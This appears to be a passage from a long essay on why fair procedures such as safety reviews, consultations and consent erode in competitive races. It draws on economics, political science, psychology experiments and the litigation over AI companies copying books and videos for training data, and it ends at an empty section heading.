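The multitask model applies to results as well as procedures. Most of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples of neglected work are results, such as pupils' ability to think creatively. In one version of the model, an employee who earns a bonus for current output neglects the long-term value of the equipment. Indiana's contract similarly left out accuracy, which a welfare programme needs to achieve its purpose of paying benefits to the people who qualify for them.

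Long-term safety has the same weakness. If the software firm tests whether its product will still work after five years of hospital records have piled up, it has to launch later, and the main benefit is that nobody experiences a failure the test helped prevent.

In the model, there is also a limit to what the hospitals achieve by demanding a record of the review, because the record proves that the review took place but not that the firm listened. The manager will therefore hold the review as a formality and give it as little attention as she can.

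The delay and poor visibility of their benefits therefore explain much of why procedures give way before substantive goals, even if procedures have no special weakness. We would then expect exceptions to the ordering claim, with competitors keeping a consultation that quickly finds expensive faults and dropping a safety goal that won't matter for ten years.

Procedure may still differ from other things whose benefits come late, such as maintenance. Late results usually arrive eventually, as when a neglected machine breaks and someone can add up the repairs. But if a photographer uses a customer's portrait without asking, nothing may ever happen that shows what her permission was worth, even though she was entitled to refuse. This difference applies only to the part of a procedure's value that doesn't depend on results. To find out how much it matters, one would have to compare a consultation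 with a safety test that takes equally long and whose practical benefits are equally late and hard to measure. If competitors regularly cancelled the consultation first, then being procedural would itself make a step more likely to be dropped.

Facebook's moderation is close to the opposite comparison, in which the procedure is similar but mistakes differ in visibility. Susser, citing 2021 reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, recounts that the company's ordinary system wrongly removed a significant number of posts. For politicians, celebrities and other prominent users, Facebook added a slower review by better-trained staff before it removed anything, because it feared publicity about mistakes. It paid for careful procedure where it expected to hear about its errors at once. Prominent users are also worth more to Facebook, so visibility may not be the whole reason.

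## Why does procedure lack organised defenders in a race?

A senator whose post disappears from Facebook can call a reporter the same afternoon. Ordinary users can fill in a form, and the thousands with the same complaint don't know one another. Each might prefer a slower and fairer review, but that preference won't change anything unless somebody finds it worthwhile to fight for such a review.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to defend an interest that all their members share. In the scheduling software example, nurses and patients lose $45 million if the firm cancels its review. Suppose there are 900,000 of them, so that each loses $50, and that a campaign to save the review would cost $300,000, or 33 cents each. A patient who gives $20 pays one fifteen-thousandth of that cost. If her gift raises the chance of success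 by the same fraction, she can expect to get back a third of a cent. She also benefits from the review if others pay for the campaign, so she keeps her money, which economists call free riding.

The firm doesn't have this difficulty. It gains only $5 million by cancelling, but its manager can approve the decision alone, so the cancellation can go ahead despite a loss of $45 million.

Olson recognised exceptions. One member of a group may gain so much that it pays the whole cost alone. A hospital insurer that expected the review to save it $500,000 in claims would fund the whole campaign. An organisation can also attract members by offering a benefit that only members get, which Olson called a selective incentive. A nurse joins a union because it will help her if the hospital tries to dismiss her, and the union can spend part of her dues on defending the review.

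### Four procedures on Wilson's grid

The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked whether a policy's benefits go to a few people or to many, and whether its costs fall on a few or on many. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, he developed this idea most fully in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), after sending students into government agencies to test economic theories of how regulators behave, especially the "capture" theory.

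The two questions produce four kinds of politics. A teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, gives an American example of each. Spending on rivers and harbours benefits a few and costs everyone a little (client politics). Closing a tax loophole does the reverse, and usually needs an energetic champion (entrepreneurial politics). In telecommunications, a few large interests face one another (interest-group politics), while an increase in welfare spreads both benefits and costs widely (majoritarian politics). Four procedures fit the grid roughly as follows:

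| Procedure | Who mainly pays | Who mainly benefits | Kind of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety review | The firm | Many future users | Entrepreneurial |
| National public consultation | Everyone who waits for the policy | Everyone who gets a say | Majoritarian |
| Criminal trial | Taxpayers | The defendant | Client |
| Copyright licence | The company that wants to copy | The copyright owner | Interest-group |

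The details of a case can move a procedure to another row of the table. A consultation about a factory sets a few neighbours against one investor. A licence for a bestselling novel benefits a publisher with lawyers, but a licence for ten million forum posts would bring each poster only a few cents, too little to be worth suing over.

Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson classified changes in policy, so the direction of the change matters. Creating a safety review burdens a few firms to benefit many users, so it needs a champion. Abolishing the same review benefits those firms and leaves the many users worse off, which is client politics and much easier for an organised industry to win.

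The trial fits Wilson's category of client politics less well. Client politics normally favours the client, but many defendants are poor, and the textbook chapter *Interest Groups and Lobbying* notes that interest groups represent people of lower socioeconomic status badly. Defendants keep their trials mainly because the state can't lawfully punish them without one. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* cautions that Wilson's grid isn't a robust predictor, because influence also depends on who raises an issue, when, and where. A defendant can raise his objection in court before the verdict, which helps him more than a lobbyist would.

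### What a race adds

Olson and Wilson described ordinary politics. A race makes the defenders' position worse, first through secrecy. The patient who wouldn't give $20 at least knew about the review, but a firm afraid of its rival will keep its schedule confidential, and outsiders may never learn that it planned a review or cancelled one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race for AI is likely to promote such secrecy and so make robust public debate about the risks harder.

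Many of the people affected also can't know that the decision concerns them, whereas a criminal defendant is named in the charge. Skipping the software review, for example, affects a man who will break his hip in three years and wait too long for surgery in a hospital that hasn't bought the software yet. He has no reason to join a campaign now. Racing makes this problem worse by moving decisions earlier, when even fewer people can tell that they will be affected.

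The organisation may meanwhile lose its own advocates of delay. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, recounts how researchers alarmed by the pace of progress at OpenAI left to found Anthropic. Suppose four of ten managers at a company want to keep a review and three of the four resign. The majority against the review grows from six to four to six to one, and the remaining dissenter may not bother to speak. People who leave can sometimes criticise more freely, and a more careful company may set a good example. But Anthropic's founders also added a competitor, which usually raises the risk in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Transformer describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a key player in promoting the idea that the United States must keep China from building powerful AI first.

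### The charge of helping the rival

In a race, someone who defends a procedure also risks looking disloyal. In 2024 Californian legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, reports that Meta spent over $85 million on a campaign through the group American Edge Project, whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. The head of the American Edge Project said that Chinese propaganda was meant to stop Americans from building data centres and that lawmakers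 like Sanders were "walking right into it".

Ordinary people face the charge too. In a *Washington Times* opinion piece about young Americans' hostility to AI, Lilla Nora Kiss wrote that with China three to six months behind, American hesitation gives China a strategic advantage. She accepted, though, that America can enforce its competition laws without conceding the race.

The charge is partly true, because a delay does help a rival that doesn't wait. So it can be made against anyone who defends a slow procedure, whatever their reasons and however small the delay. The patient who stood to gain a third of a cent by giving $20 also risks being suspected of working for the other side.

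Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both an actual race and talk of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance. According to the summary of their argument in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), race rhetoric leads people to treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and eliminate them from research and development. The article adds that a race, whether real or only a narrative, makes dialogue between research groups and companies less likely. The rhetoric can thus discourage open discussion even when colleagues still meet, because they see anyone who raises a doubt about a system as an obstacle and learn not to raise their own.

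There is better evidence about who uses race rhetoric than about whom it silences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed articles for *Mainframes* and found that the Americans who most often used the language of competition to motivate others came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, all of which were already well organised. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, sampled 300,000 words of talk about AI in Europe and the United States and concluded that industry speakers choose their frames deliberately while advocates of safer AI do not. Neither project counted the objections that people decided not to make, but there is some testimony. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American government published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance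 in AI. A Chinese participant told her group that this opening made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

The race between America and China may be partly imaginary, but belief in it is enough to put pressure on procedure. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who calls the contest largely "a fiction" and says that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. Transformer makes a similar case, noting that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI. American officials still seem to have believed in the race. Aides to President Biden told reporters privately that they calculated every move to keep China from winning.

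Defenders of procedure can also accept that nations are competing over AI but deny that this justifies dropping safeguards. Abiri (2025) takes this position in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that dropping safeguards gains nations very little. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, which suggests that any lead gained by cancelling a review would be short. Abiri also notes that a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 but never became law, even though its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The ban would have taken power from fifty state governments, which already had lawyers, officials and allies in Congress.

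### No place to settle the order of values

Even a well-organised group needs somewhere to take its case. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) argue in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* that American policymakers have no venue for discussing whether to build a value into technology at all, or how to rank conflicting values. In the hospital example, one regulator might check that the software protects medical records and another that it works, but neither has the job of deciding whether patients' right to object matters more than having the software two months sooner.

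Engineers then settle the question without discussing it. If they program the software to fill every gap in the surgeons' day, they have ranked efficiency above the convenience of patients who live far away, but the ranking will look like a technical setting. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that technology can hide value choices from public scrutiny in this way. They do not trust companies to provide a forum for debating these choices, because private governance can produce "symbolic or ceremonial structures" that make corporate decisions look legitimate. They would give agencies with expertise in each field more technical staff and involve the public throughout a system's development and use.

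Mulligan, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and Bamberger take their examples from that administration. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His adviser David Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right. But R1 can't have caused Trump to drop the order's safeguards, because Responsible Statecraft had reported his vow to repeal the order while he was still a candidate. Rivalry with China in general may have contributed.

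The lack of a forum predates the present race, and Mulligan and Bamberger first described it in 2018. A race makes the lack more harmful, because the first system on the market may settle the ranking for everyone.

### Before the decision or after it

Some defenders of procedure are already organised when a race begins. Lawyers have bar associations, which in many American states they must join to practise, and they earn part of their living from hearings. They protect trials better than other procedures, because a defence lawyer is in the room before the verdict and a judge can refuse to go on without one.

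Unions can also act early. After a strike of nearly four months in 2023, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won terms that require film studios to get actors' consent before making digital replicas of them. Consent therefore sometimes has organised defenders in a technological race. But these terms cover only people with a union and a contract, and people whose family photographs are on the internet have no union to negotiate such terms for them.

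Courts and civil-liberties groups usually get involved later. A court waits for someone to bring a case, and an American federal court generally requires a plaintiff who has suffered an injury or is about to. The American Civil Liberties Union's Idaho branch represented the disabled adults in *K.W. v. Armstrong* after the state had cut their budgets. Courts also don't always defend procedure. The Dutch Council of State ruled against parents for years, and the Supreme Court ruled that Mr Eldridge's hearing could take place after his benefits stopped.

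Copyright owners are organised and have an enforceable right. They can lobby before a law changes, and they need to, because OpenAI has cited competition with China in asking the American government to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. But they often discover copying only after it has happened, and authors sued AI companies after their work had been copied.

Safety reviews have more support than their place on the grid suggests, because a few rich donors care about preventing catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has funded policy research centres and a programme that has placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. This is Olson's case of one member paying for a benefit the whole group shares. The publication Transformer, which the same foundation funds, reports that this network of centres and fellows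 also helped shape Biden's policy of racing China. On the other side, one political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched has raised over $100 million for candidates who favour faster AI development.

Public consultation has the weakest defence of the four procedures. Neighbours will turn out for a hearing about a factory, sometimes to block it, but few people will campaign for the chance to comment on a national AI policy. Donors can't fully make up for this, because a consultation requires the people affected to take part, whereas an expert can insist on patients' safety without ever having met them. Unless a government creates an office to speak for the people affected, they may have nobody to defend them before the decision and no way to sue afterwards.

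A defender who acts only after a firm skips a procedure can still protect it if the firm expects the challenge. The software firm gains $5 million by skipping its review. If it expected a 10 percent chance of paying $60 million in damages, its expected loss would be $6 million, so it would hold the review. With damages of only $20 million, the expected loss would fall to $2 million, and the firm would skip the review and set that amount aside.

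## Do people keep to fair procedure when they care about the outcome?

A manager may keep a review that she could cancel without being sued, simply because she thinks patients deserve a say. Voters and customers may also punish an organisation that shuts people out. How well these attitudes protect fair procedure depends on how strong they are when people also want a particular result.

### The wish to be heard

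In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker described experiments in which students were accused of breaking the rules of a business game. Some had a trial with a lawyer for each side, while others had a trial where a single investigator gathered all the evidence. The students rated the trials with opposing lawyers fairer whether they won or lost.

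The psychologist Tom Tyler studied this question outside the laboratory. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or the courts, opinions of these authorities depended more on whether the procedure had seemed fair than on whether the result was favourable. But Tyler measured impressions of fairness and had no control over what the police did, so the result may have influenced how fair the procedure seemed, as when a driver who escapes a fine decides afterwards that the officer was fair.

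People also value speaking when it can't change the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) let some students comment on a work target before an experimenter set it, and others only afterwards. A third group couldn't comment at all. The students who spoke in time thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. This suggests that people want a hearing for more than its influence on the decision. A council that has already promised an investor his permit could therefore still benefit from holding a hearing, and the psychologist Robert MacCoun has warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation.

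### Procedure against a favourable result

A fair procedure increases acceptance of a decision only if people see the procedure as fair and this makes them more willing to accept the result. The total effect is the product of these two effects, so it can be small even when both steps work. Suppose a referendum raises perceived fairness by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each full point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.5. The referendum then raises acceptance by only 0.15.

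*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports 27 Swedish experiments that varied both the procedure and the result. Eighteen used imaginary decisions, such as whether local schools should ban religious symbols. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, an average of $290 each, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and chose at random how each class would decide. In one of these nine, they made some classes vote again after the first vote had gone the "wrong" way.

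Getting the result they wanted affected people's acceptance of a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. This was true even when the researchers compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives, a bigger change than most governments can offer. It rarely mattered whether experts or representatives made the decision. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got their way also rated the procedure as fairer, so part of what looks like respect for procedure is satisfaction with the result. A further experiment with 1,001 Swedish adults concerned a local ban on begging, then a live political issue. A referendum did not make people significantly more willing to accept the decision than a council vote did, while a favourable result made a large difference.

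Most participants in the main experiments were pupils aged 16 to 19, and all the decisions affected groups. Someone who loses her own benefits may care more about a hearing than someone whose town bans begging. Esaiasson and colleagues also acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust over many decisions, an effect their experiments could not detect. They asked participants whether they would accept a decision, not whether they would break a rule to change it.

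Esaiasson found that citizens reward politicians more for listening and explaining than for following majority opinion. But citizens who didn't get the policy they wanted had trouble believing that the politicians had listened. An organisation that holds a hearing may therefore get little credit for it from the people it most needed to convince.

### When the right answer seems obvious

The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral convictions, which are beliefs that something is right or wrong rather than just preferable. In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence* (2001), she and David Houston asked people to judge the death of a murder suspect. In one version the state executed him after a trial, and in another a vigilante killed him before he could be tried. Readers thought his death about equally fair in both versions when the story made his guilt clear, but the trial made a difference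 to their judgment when his guilt was uncertain.

These readers treated the trial only as a way to find out who was guilty, so they saw no need for one once they knew. But they knew only because the experimenters had told them, whereas a crowd outside a real courthouse may be just as convinced and be wrong.

Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen (2002) found a similar pattern in the case of Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban whom armed American agents took from his relatives in Miami so that he could return to his father. People with a moral conviction about where he belonged judged the fairness of the raid largely by whether they agreed with its result. Their earlier views of the government's procedures did little to predict their reaction. Because the researchers could not assign convictions at random, people with strong convictions may have differed in other ways too.

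An issue's importance can have the same effect even if nobody mentions morality. Esaiasson and colleagues describe survey experiments by Earle and Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States, in which the procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. If this finding is general, procedure stops influencing competitors when they think the most depends on winning.

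### How much policy a voter will give up

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, came closer to measuring what people would sacrifice. In a nationally representative survey in 2018, 1,691 Americans made 21,604 choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies and personal details. In some pairs, one candidate also supported something undemocratic, such as ignoring rulings by judges appointed by the other party, or closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party.

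In the model behind the survey, a voter counts against each candidate

*a* × (distance between their policies)² + *d* if the candidate is undemocratic,

and chooses the candidate with the lower total. Here *a* is the weight she gives to policy and *d* the weight she gives to democracy. Suppose policy runs from 0 to 1, *a* is 10 and *d* is 1. One candidate stands at 0.3 and the other at 0.7. If both are democratic, everyone above 0.5 votes for the second. If the second is undemocratic, he keeps only the voters above 0.625. The voters between 0.375 and 0.625, a quarter of the scale, will always choose the democrat, whichever candidate that is. Now move the candidates to 0.1 and 0.9. The same weights leave only an eighth of the scale, from 0.4375 to 0.5625. The voters value democracy as much as before, but the election has more at stake.

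The policy gap between the candidates works like the value of the prize in the software race. The survey results support this. 15.9 percent of respondents abandoned the undemocratic candidate when the two candidates' policies were identical or their differences cancelled out, and the share fell substantially as the policies moved apart.

Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. In pairs that resembled real American elections, with the usual combinations of party and policy, the loss was only 3.5 percentage points. When the candidates came from different parties, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate if both candidates were democratic, and 54.8 percent still did if their own party's candidate took an undemocratic position. Only about 13 percent of those who would otherwise have supported their party's candidate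 therefore switched to the opponent. The great majority of respondents had correctly rated the practices as undemocratic earlier in the survey, so confusion about the rules does not explain their choices.

Graham and Svolik also estimated how much each consideration weighed in the choices:

| Consideration | Weight |
|---|---|
| Social policy | 32.8% |
| Economic policy | 27.1% |
| Party | 22.0% |
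| Democracy | 18.1% |

This is some of the best evidence for the ordering claim, because the voters could give up either a procedure or a goal. Democracy came last of the four, but they still valued it. To avoid an undemocratic candidate, a typical voter would accept an economic policy that was further from her own by about half the scale.

The ranking depends on what the candidates did. Redrawing districts to give one's own party two extra seats is a milder offence than cancelling an election, and respondents would presumably have given democracy more weight if the survey had included worse offences. They did distinguish between the offences it included. A candidate who wanted to prosecute journalists lost 16.1 points, while one who wanted to ban a protest lost 10.2. Respondents punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more than either.

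The choices were also hypothetical, but a 2017 election in Montana provided a real test. The night before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted after the news, using each group's votes in 2016 as a baseline. Only politically moderate precincts punished him by voting across party lines, and he won by 50.2 percent to 44.1 percent. The weak reaction is more striking because an assault shows bad character as well as contempt for a free press, but for the same reason it is less clear how much the reaction reflects voters' views on procedure.

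### Fear

The pandemic let researchers measure how willing people were to give up fair procedure for a different goal, staying alive. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. In the countries where the researchers asked about it every week, for example, 57 percent of people were willing to suspend democratic procedures and give their leader more power so that the government could act swiftly.

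Frightened people might differ from calm ones in many ways, so the researchers used weekly changes in local deaths to isolate the effect of fear. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in worry about health raised people's willingness to make each sacrifice by these amounts:

| Sacrifice | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Suspend democratic procedures | 22.9 |
| Accept government control of the media | 17.4 |
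| Relax privacy protections | 12.9 |
| Give up their own rights in general | 10.5 |

Responses to the procedural item changed most. But it was worded as if suspending parliament would bring swift action, and respondents who doubted this had no easy way to say so.

Alsan and colleagues checked the result with an experiment in six countries. They showed a random half of the participants how quickly the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals. This information raised fear by about an eighth of a standard deviation and willingness to give up one's own rights by roughly 2 points on the same scale, which corresponds to 16 points for a full standard deviation of fear. The effect of the information is modest, but a real epidemic frightens people more than a few screens of text.

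Some groups were less willing than others to make the exchange. People in the poorest quarter of the population were 14 points less willing to give up rights than those in the richest quarter, and black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, although the pandemic hit black communities especially hard. South Koreans who fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close family did, were also more reluctant. People who have reason to expect bad treatment from officials may value protection against them more, but they are also less likely to be among those who decide whether to suspend it.

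### Competition itself

None of these experiments made people compete, but a well-known experiment by Falk and Szech (2013) did. They offered German students 10 euros if they let a healthy laboratory mouse die. About 46 percent accepted that amount or less when they decided alone. In a market where a buyer and a seller bargained over the mouse, about 72 percent of sellers agreed to a deal. In later experiments, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found evidence that people also behave worse when they face the same choice repeatedly without a market, so repetition rather than the market may account for the difference.

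In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked many research teams to design their own experiments on the same question, to get past such disputes over a single design. They chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random and ran the 45 that the teams completed, with 18,123 online participants. In one experiment, people were paid 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a rival, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another experiment, the best of 25 people at a dull computer task won 10 pounds, and everyone then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

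On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, less than half the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect. If behaviour follows a normal curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

The effects also varied between designs by more than chance would explain. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.17 around the average, which implies that competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Anyone who cites a single experiment to show that competition corrupts or civilises people may have picked a design that suits their argument. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect.

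The condition for the software race implies that competition should do most harm where bad behaviour helps someone win. Bad behaviour helped someone win in 26 of the 45 designs, including the puzzles but not the charity. Huber and colleagues found no clear evidence that competition had a larger effect in those designs. This counts mildly against the prediction, but they had little statistical power to detect such a difference. The stakes were also a few pounds between strangers, far lower than in a contract that decides whether a firm survives.

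### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Competition gives people an excuse to skip fair procedure as well as an incentive. A photographer who refuses to sell a portrait without asking the sitter may lose the sale to another who doesn't ask. The sitter is no better off, so the first photographer's refusal can seem pointless.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested this "replacement excuse" in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* by comparing people who could take a selfish action with people who knew that someone else could take it if they declined. People were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could do so in their place, but only if no existing social norm condemned the action.

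If this holds outside the laboratory, an old and widely understood procedure should survive competition better than a new one. Few surgeons would justify skipping a patient's consent by saying that a rival clinic does it. A company doing something that has no established customs yet could use that excuse much more easily, even if the people affected would object just as strongly once they understood what it was doing. However, the experiment studied selfishness in general and did not test consent.

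### People in a hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students at Princeton to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The researchers had told some students they were late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare.

| How hurried | Students | Stopped to help |
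|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Medium | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Nineteen of the students were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, who stopped to help an injured stranger. Ten of them helped, compared with 6 of the 21 who had another topic. Darley and Batson did not consider this difference significant, but the psychologist Anthony Greenwald (1975) replied that the experiment was too small to show that the parable made no difference. The small sample also makes the famous 10 percent figure unreliable, since two more helpful students would have raised it to 30 percent.

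In a follow-up experiment in 1978, Batson and colleagues found that hurried students usually failed to stop if they believed the experimenter badly needed them to arrive. Most stopped despite the hurry if they thought their arrival was unimportant. This suggests that the students who didn't stop were torn between two obligations rather than indifferent. Many people who cut a consultation short may likewise feel that they owe the time to someone else, such as patients waiting for a drug.

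The hurried students neglected an outcome, helping a sick man, rather than a procedure. If haste pushes aside whatever isn't part of the immediate task, goals outside that task are as vulnerable as procedures.

### Losing a procedure or losing a goal

A test of the ordering claim has to let people give up either a procedure or a goal, and it has to change how hard they are competing. The main experiments each do part of this:

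| Study | What the researchers varied | What people could give up |
|---|---|---|
| Graham and Svolik | Party, policies and conduct of candidates | Democratic rules, policies or party |
| Alsan and colleagues | Fear for health | Rights and democratic procedures |
| Huber and colleagues | Competition | Mostly honesty, donations or generosity |
| Bartling and Özdemir | Whether someone else could act instead | An unselfish choice |
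| Darley and Batson | Hurry | Help for a stranger |

Graham and Svolik's voters could give up either fair procedure or the outcome they wanted, but their choices show the effect of higher stakes, not of a closer rival. Alsan and colleagues also asked people whether they would endure substantial economic losses, since economic security is a goal one might give up for health. But this was a secondary question, and their main results compare one liberty with another.

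The 45 competition experiments allow a rough test of the ordering claim. Cheating breaks a rule about how to compete, while giving to charity brings about a result, so if the claim is right, we might expect competition to increase cheating more than it reduces donations. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effect differed between kinds of behaviour. But only nine designs measured donations, against 23 that measured cheating, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Honesty is also an imperfect proxy for consent or a hearing, because a liar usually knows he is doing wrong, whereas a manager who cancels a consultation may think she is being efficient.

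## What happened to consent in the race for AI training data?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build them from enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by other people. The companies mostly didn't ask those people for permission, and lawsuits have since made some of the companies' reasons public.

### Why asking is slow

A language model learns by predicting hidden words in passages of text, and the training program adjusts it depending on whether each guess was right. This happens billions or trillions of times, according to Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a case that thirteen authors brought against Meta. The text has to be varied, since a model trained only on social media posts would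 be bad at writing computer code. Books are especially valuable because they stay coherent over hundreds of pages, which helps a model handle long prompts. By 2024 the leading chatbots had learned from as many as three trillion words, about twice the number in Oxford's Bodleian Library, according to The New York Times.

Suppose a company wants books by a million authors, and it takes an hour to find each author, explain the use and agree on terms. That is a million hours, or a year's work for 500 people. A large company can afford this, but it wouldn't have permission for all the books by next month. Getting consent for text from the web is harder still, because many people post under invented names and leave no contact details.

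### Silence as permission

Search engines faced the same problem in the 1990s and dealt with it by custom. They use crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. In 1994 the engineer Martijn Koster proposed that website owners post a file called robots.txt, listing the parts of their site that crawlers should avoid. Search engines didn't have to obey the file, but the large ones generally did. The file works as an opt-out, so search engines treated owners who posted nothing as willing to have their pages copied. Most owners liked this arrangement because search engines sent them visitors.

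A website owner's past silence about crawling can't count as consent to AI training. A gardener who let crawlers copy her advice on roses in 2010 expected readers in return. She couldn't have known that a chatbot would one day answer questions about roses without sending anyone to her site. AI developers could also get copies of websites without crawling them themselves. About two-thirds of the data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies websites and gives the copies away.

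The researchers who built these systems had no tradition of asking for consent either. *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win* (Lee, 2025) explains that academic AI researchers had long downloaded whatever data they needed without worrying much about copyright. They had some reason for this, since the law is lenient towards academic research and early models had little commercial value.

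This matters for the ordering claim, because a company can't give up a procedure it never followed. Scraping of ordinary web pages shows that developers trained without consent, but not that a race made them stop asking. Better evidence comes from cases where a company planned to ask, or faced a rule against copying, and copied anyway.

### What the newspapers found first

The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had run out of reputable English text in late 2021, so its researchers built a speech recognition tool, Whisper, and a team used it to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Some employees discussed whether this broke YouTube's rules, which prohibit using its videos for applications independent of the platform. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped collect the videos.

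Google also transcribed YouTube videos, whose creators hold the copyrights. In 2023 it broadened its terms of service, partly to use public Google Docs and restaurant reviews for more of its AI products. Users arguably consented to this in form only, since someone who reviews a restaurant is unlikely to read the new terms. Google replied that it used some YouTube content under agreements with creators, and no data from its office apps outside an experimental programme.

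Managers, lawyers and engineers at Meta discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to get its books. They also discussed collecting copyrighted material from across the internet even if that led to lawsuits, because negotiating licences would take too long.

The newspaper had recordings of the Meta meetings but relied on unnamed sources for much of the rest. It also had a stake in the subject, because it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over its own articles. But court records later supported its main point about Meta.

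### Anthropic's library

Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, set out what the company had done and decided part of the case.

Anthropic was founded in January 2021. By February at the latest, a co-founder had downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books he knew were pirated. In June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a "shadow library" that offers books free whether or not they are under copyright. Anthropic downloaded another two million in 2022. Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books in many places but preferred to steal them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog".

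The company later became less keen on training with pirated books for legal reasons, though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept going, as another large technology company soon did with one publisher. Turvey's team instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

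Anthropic stopped taking books without paying, but it still didn't ask authors for permission. An author whose novel it bought second-hand received nothing from the sale and had no chance to refuse its use for training.

The authors argued that all this infringed their copyright. Anthropic relied on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose.

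Alsup treated the three kinds of copy differently:

- Copies made to train models were fair use. He called this use transformative, "spectacularly so", and compared it to a reader who learns to write from the books she has read.
- Scans of purchased books were fair use too, since each scan replaced one paper copy and Anthropic didn't share them.
- Pirated copies kept in a permanent library were not. Anthropic retained them even after it had decided never to train on them, and they replaced copies it could have bought.

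No jury tested the account of the piracy. Because Anthropic had asked to win without a trial, Alsup had to accept the authors' version of the facts. He ordered a trial, but the company settled before it took place. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

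At that rate the settlement covers about 500,000 works. Buying a new copy of each at $20 would have cost Anthropic $10 million. Even a 10 percent chance of paying $1.5 billion is an expected loss of $150 million, so piracy was a bad bet unless the company thought the risk was tiny. A company that learns this lesson will buy the books, as Anthropic did, but it has no new reason to ask the authors for consent.

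### Meta stops negotiating

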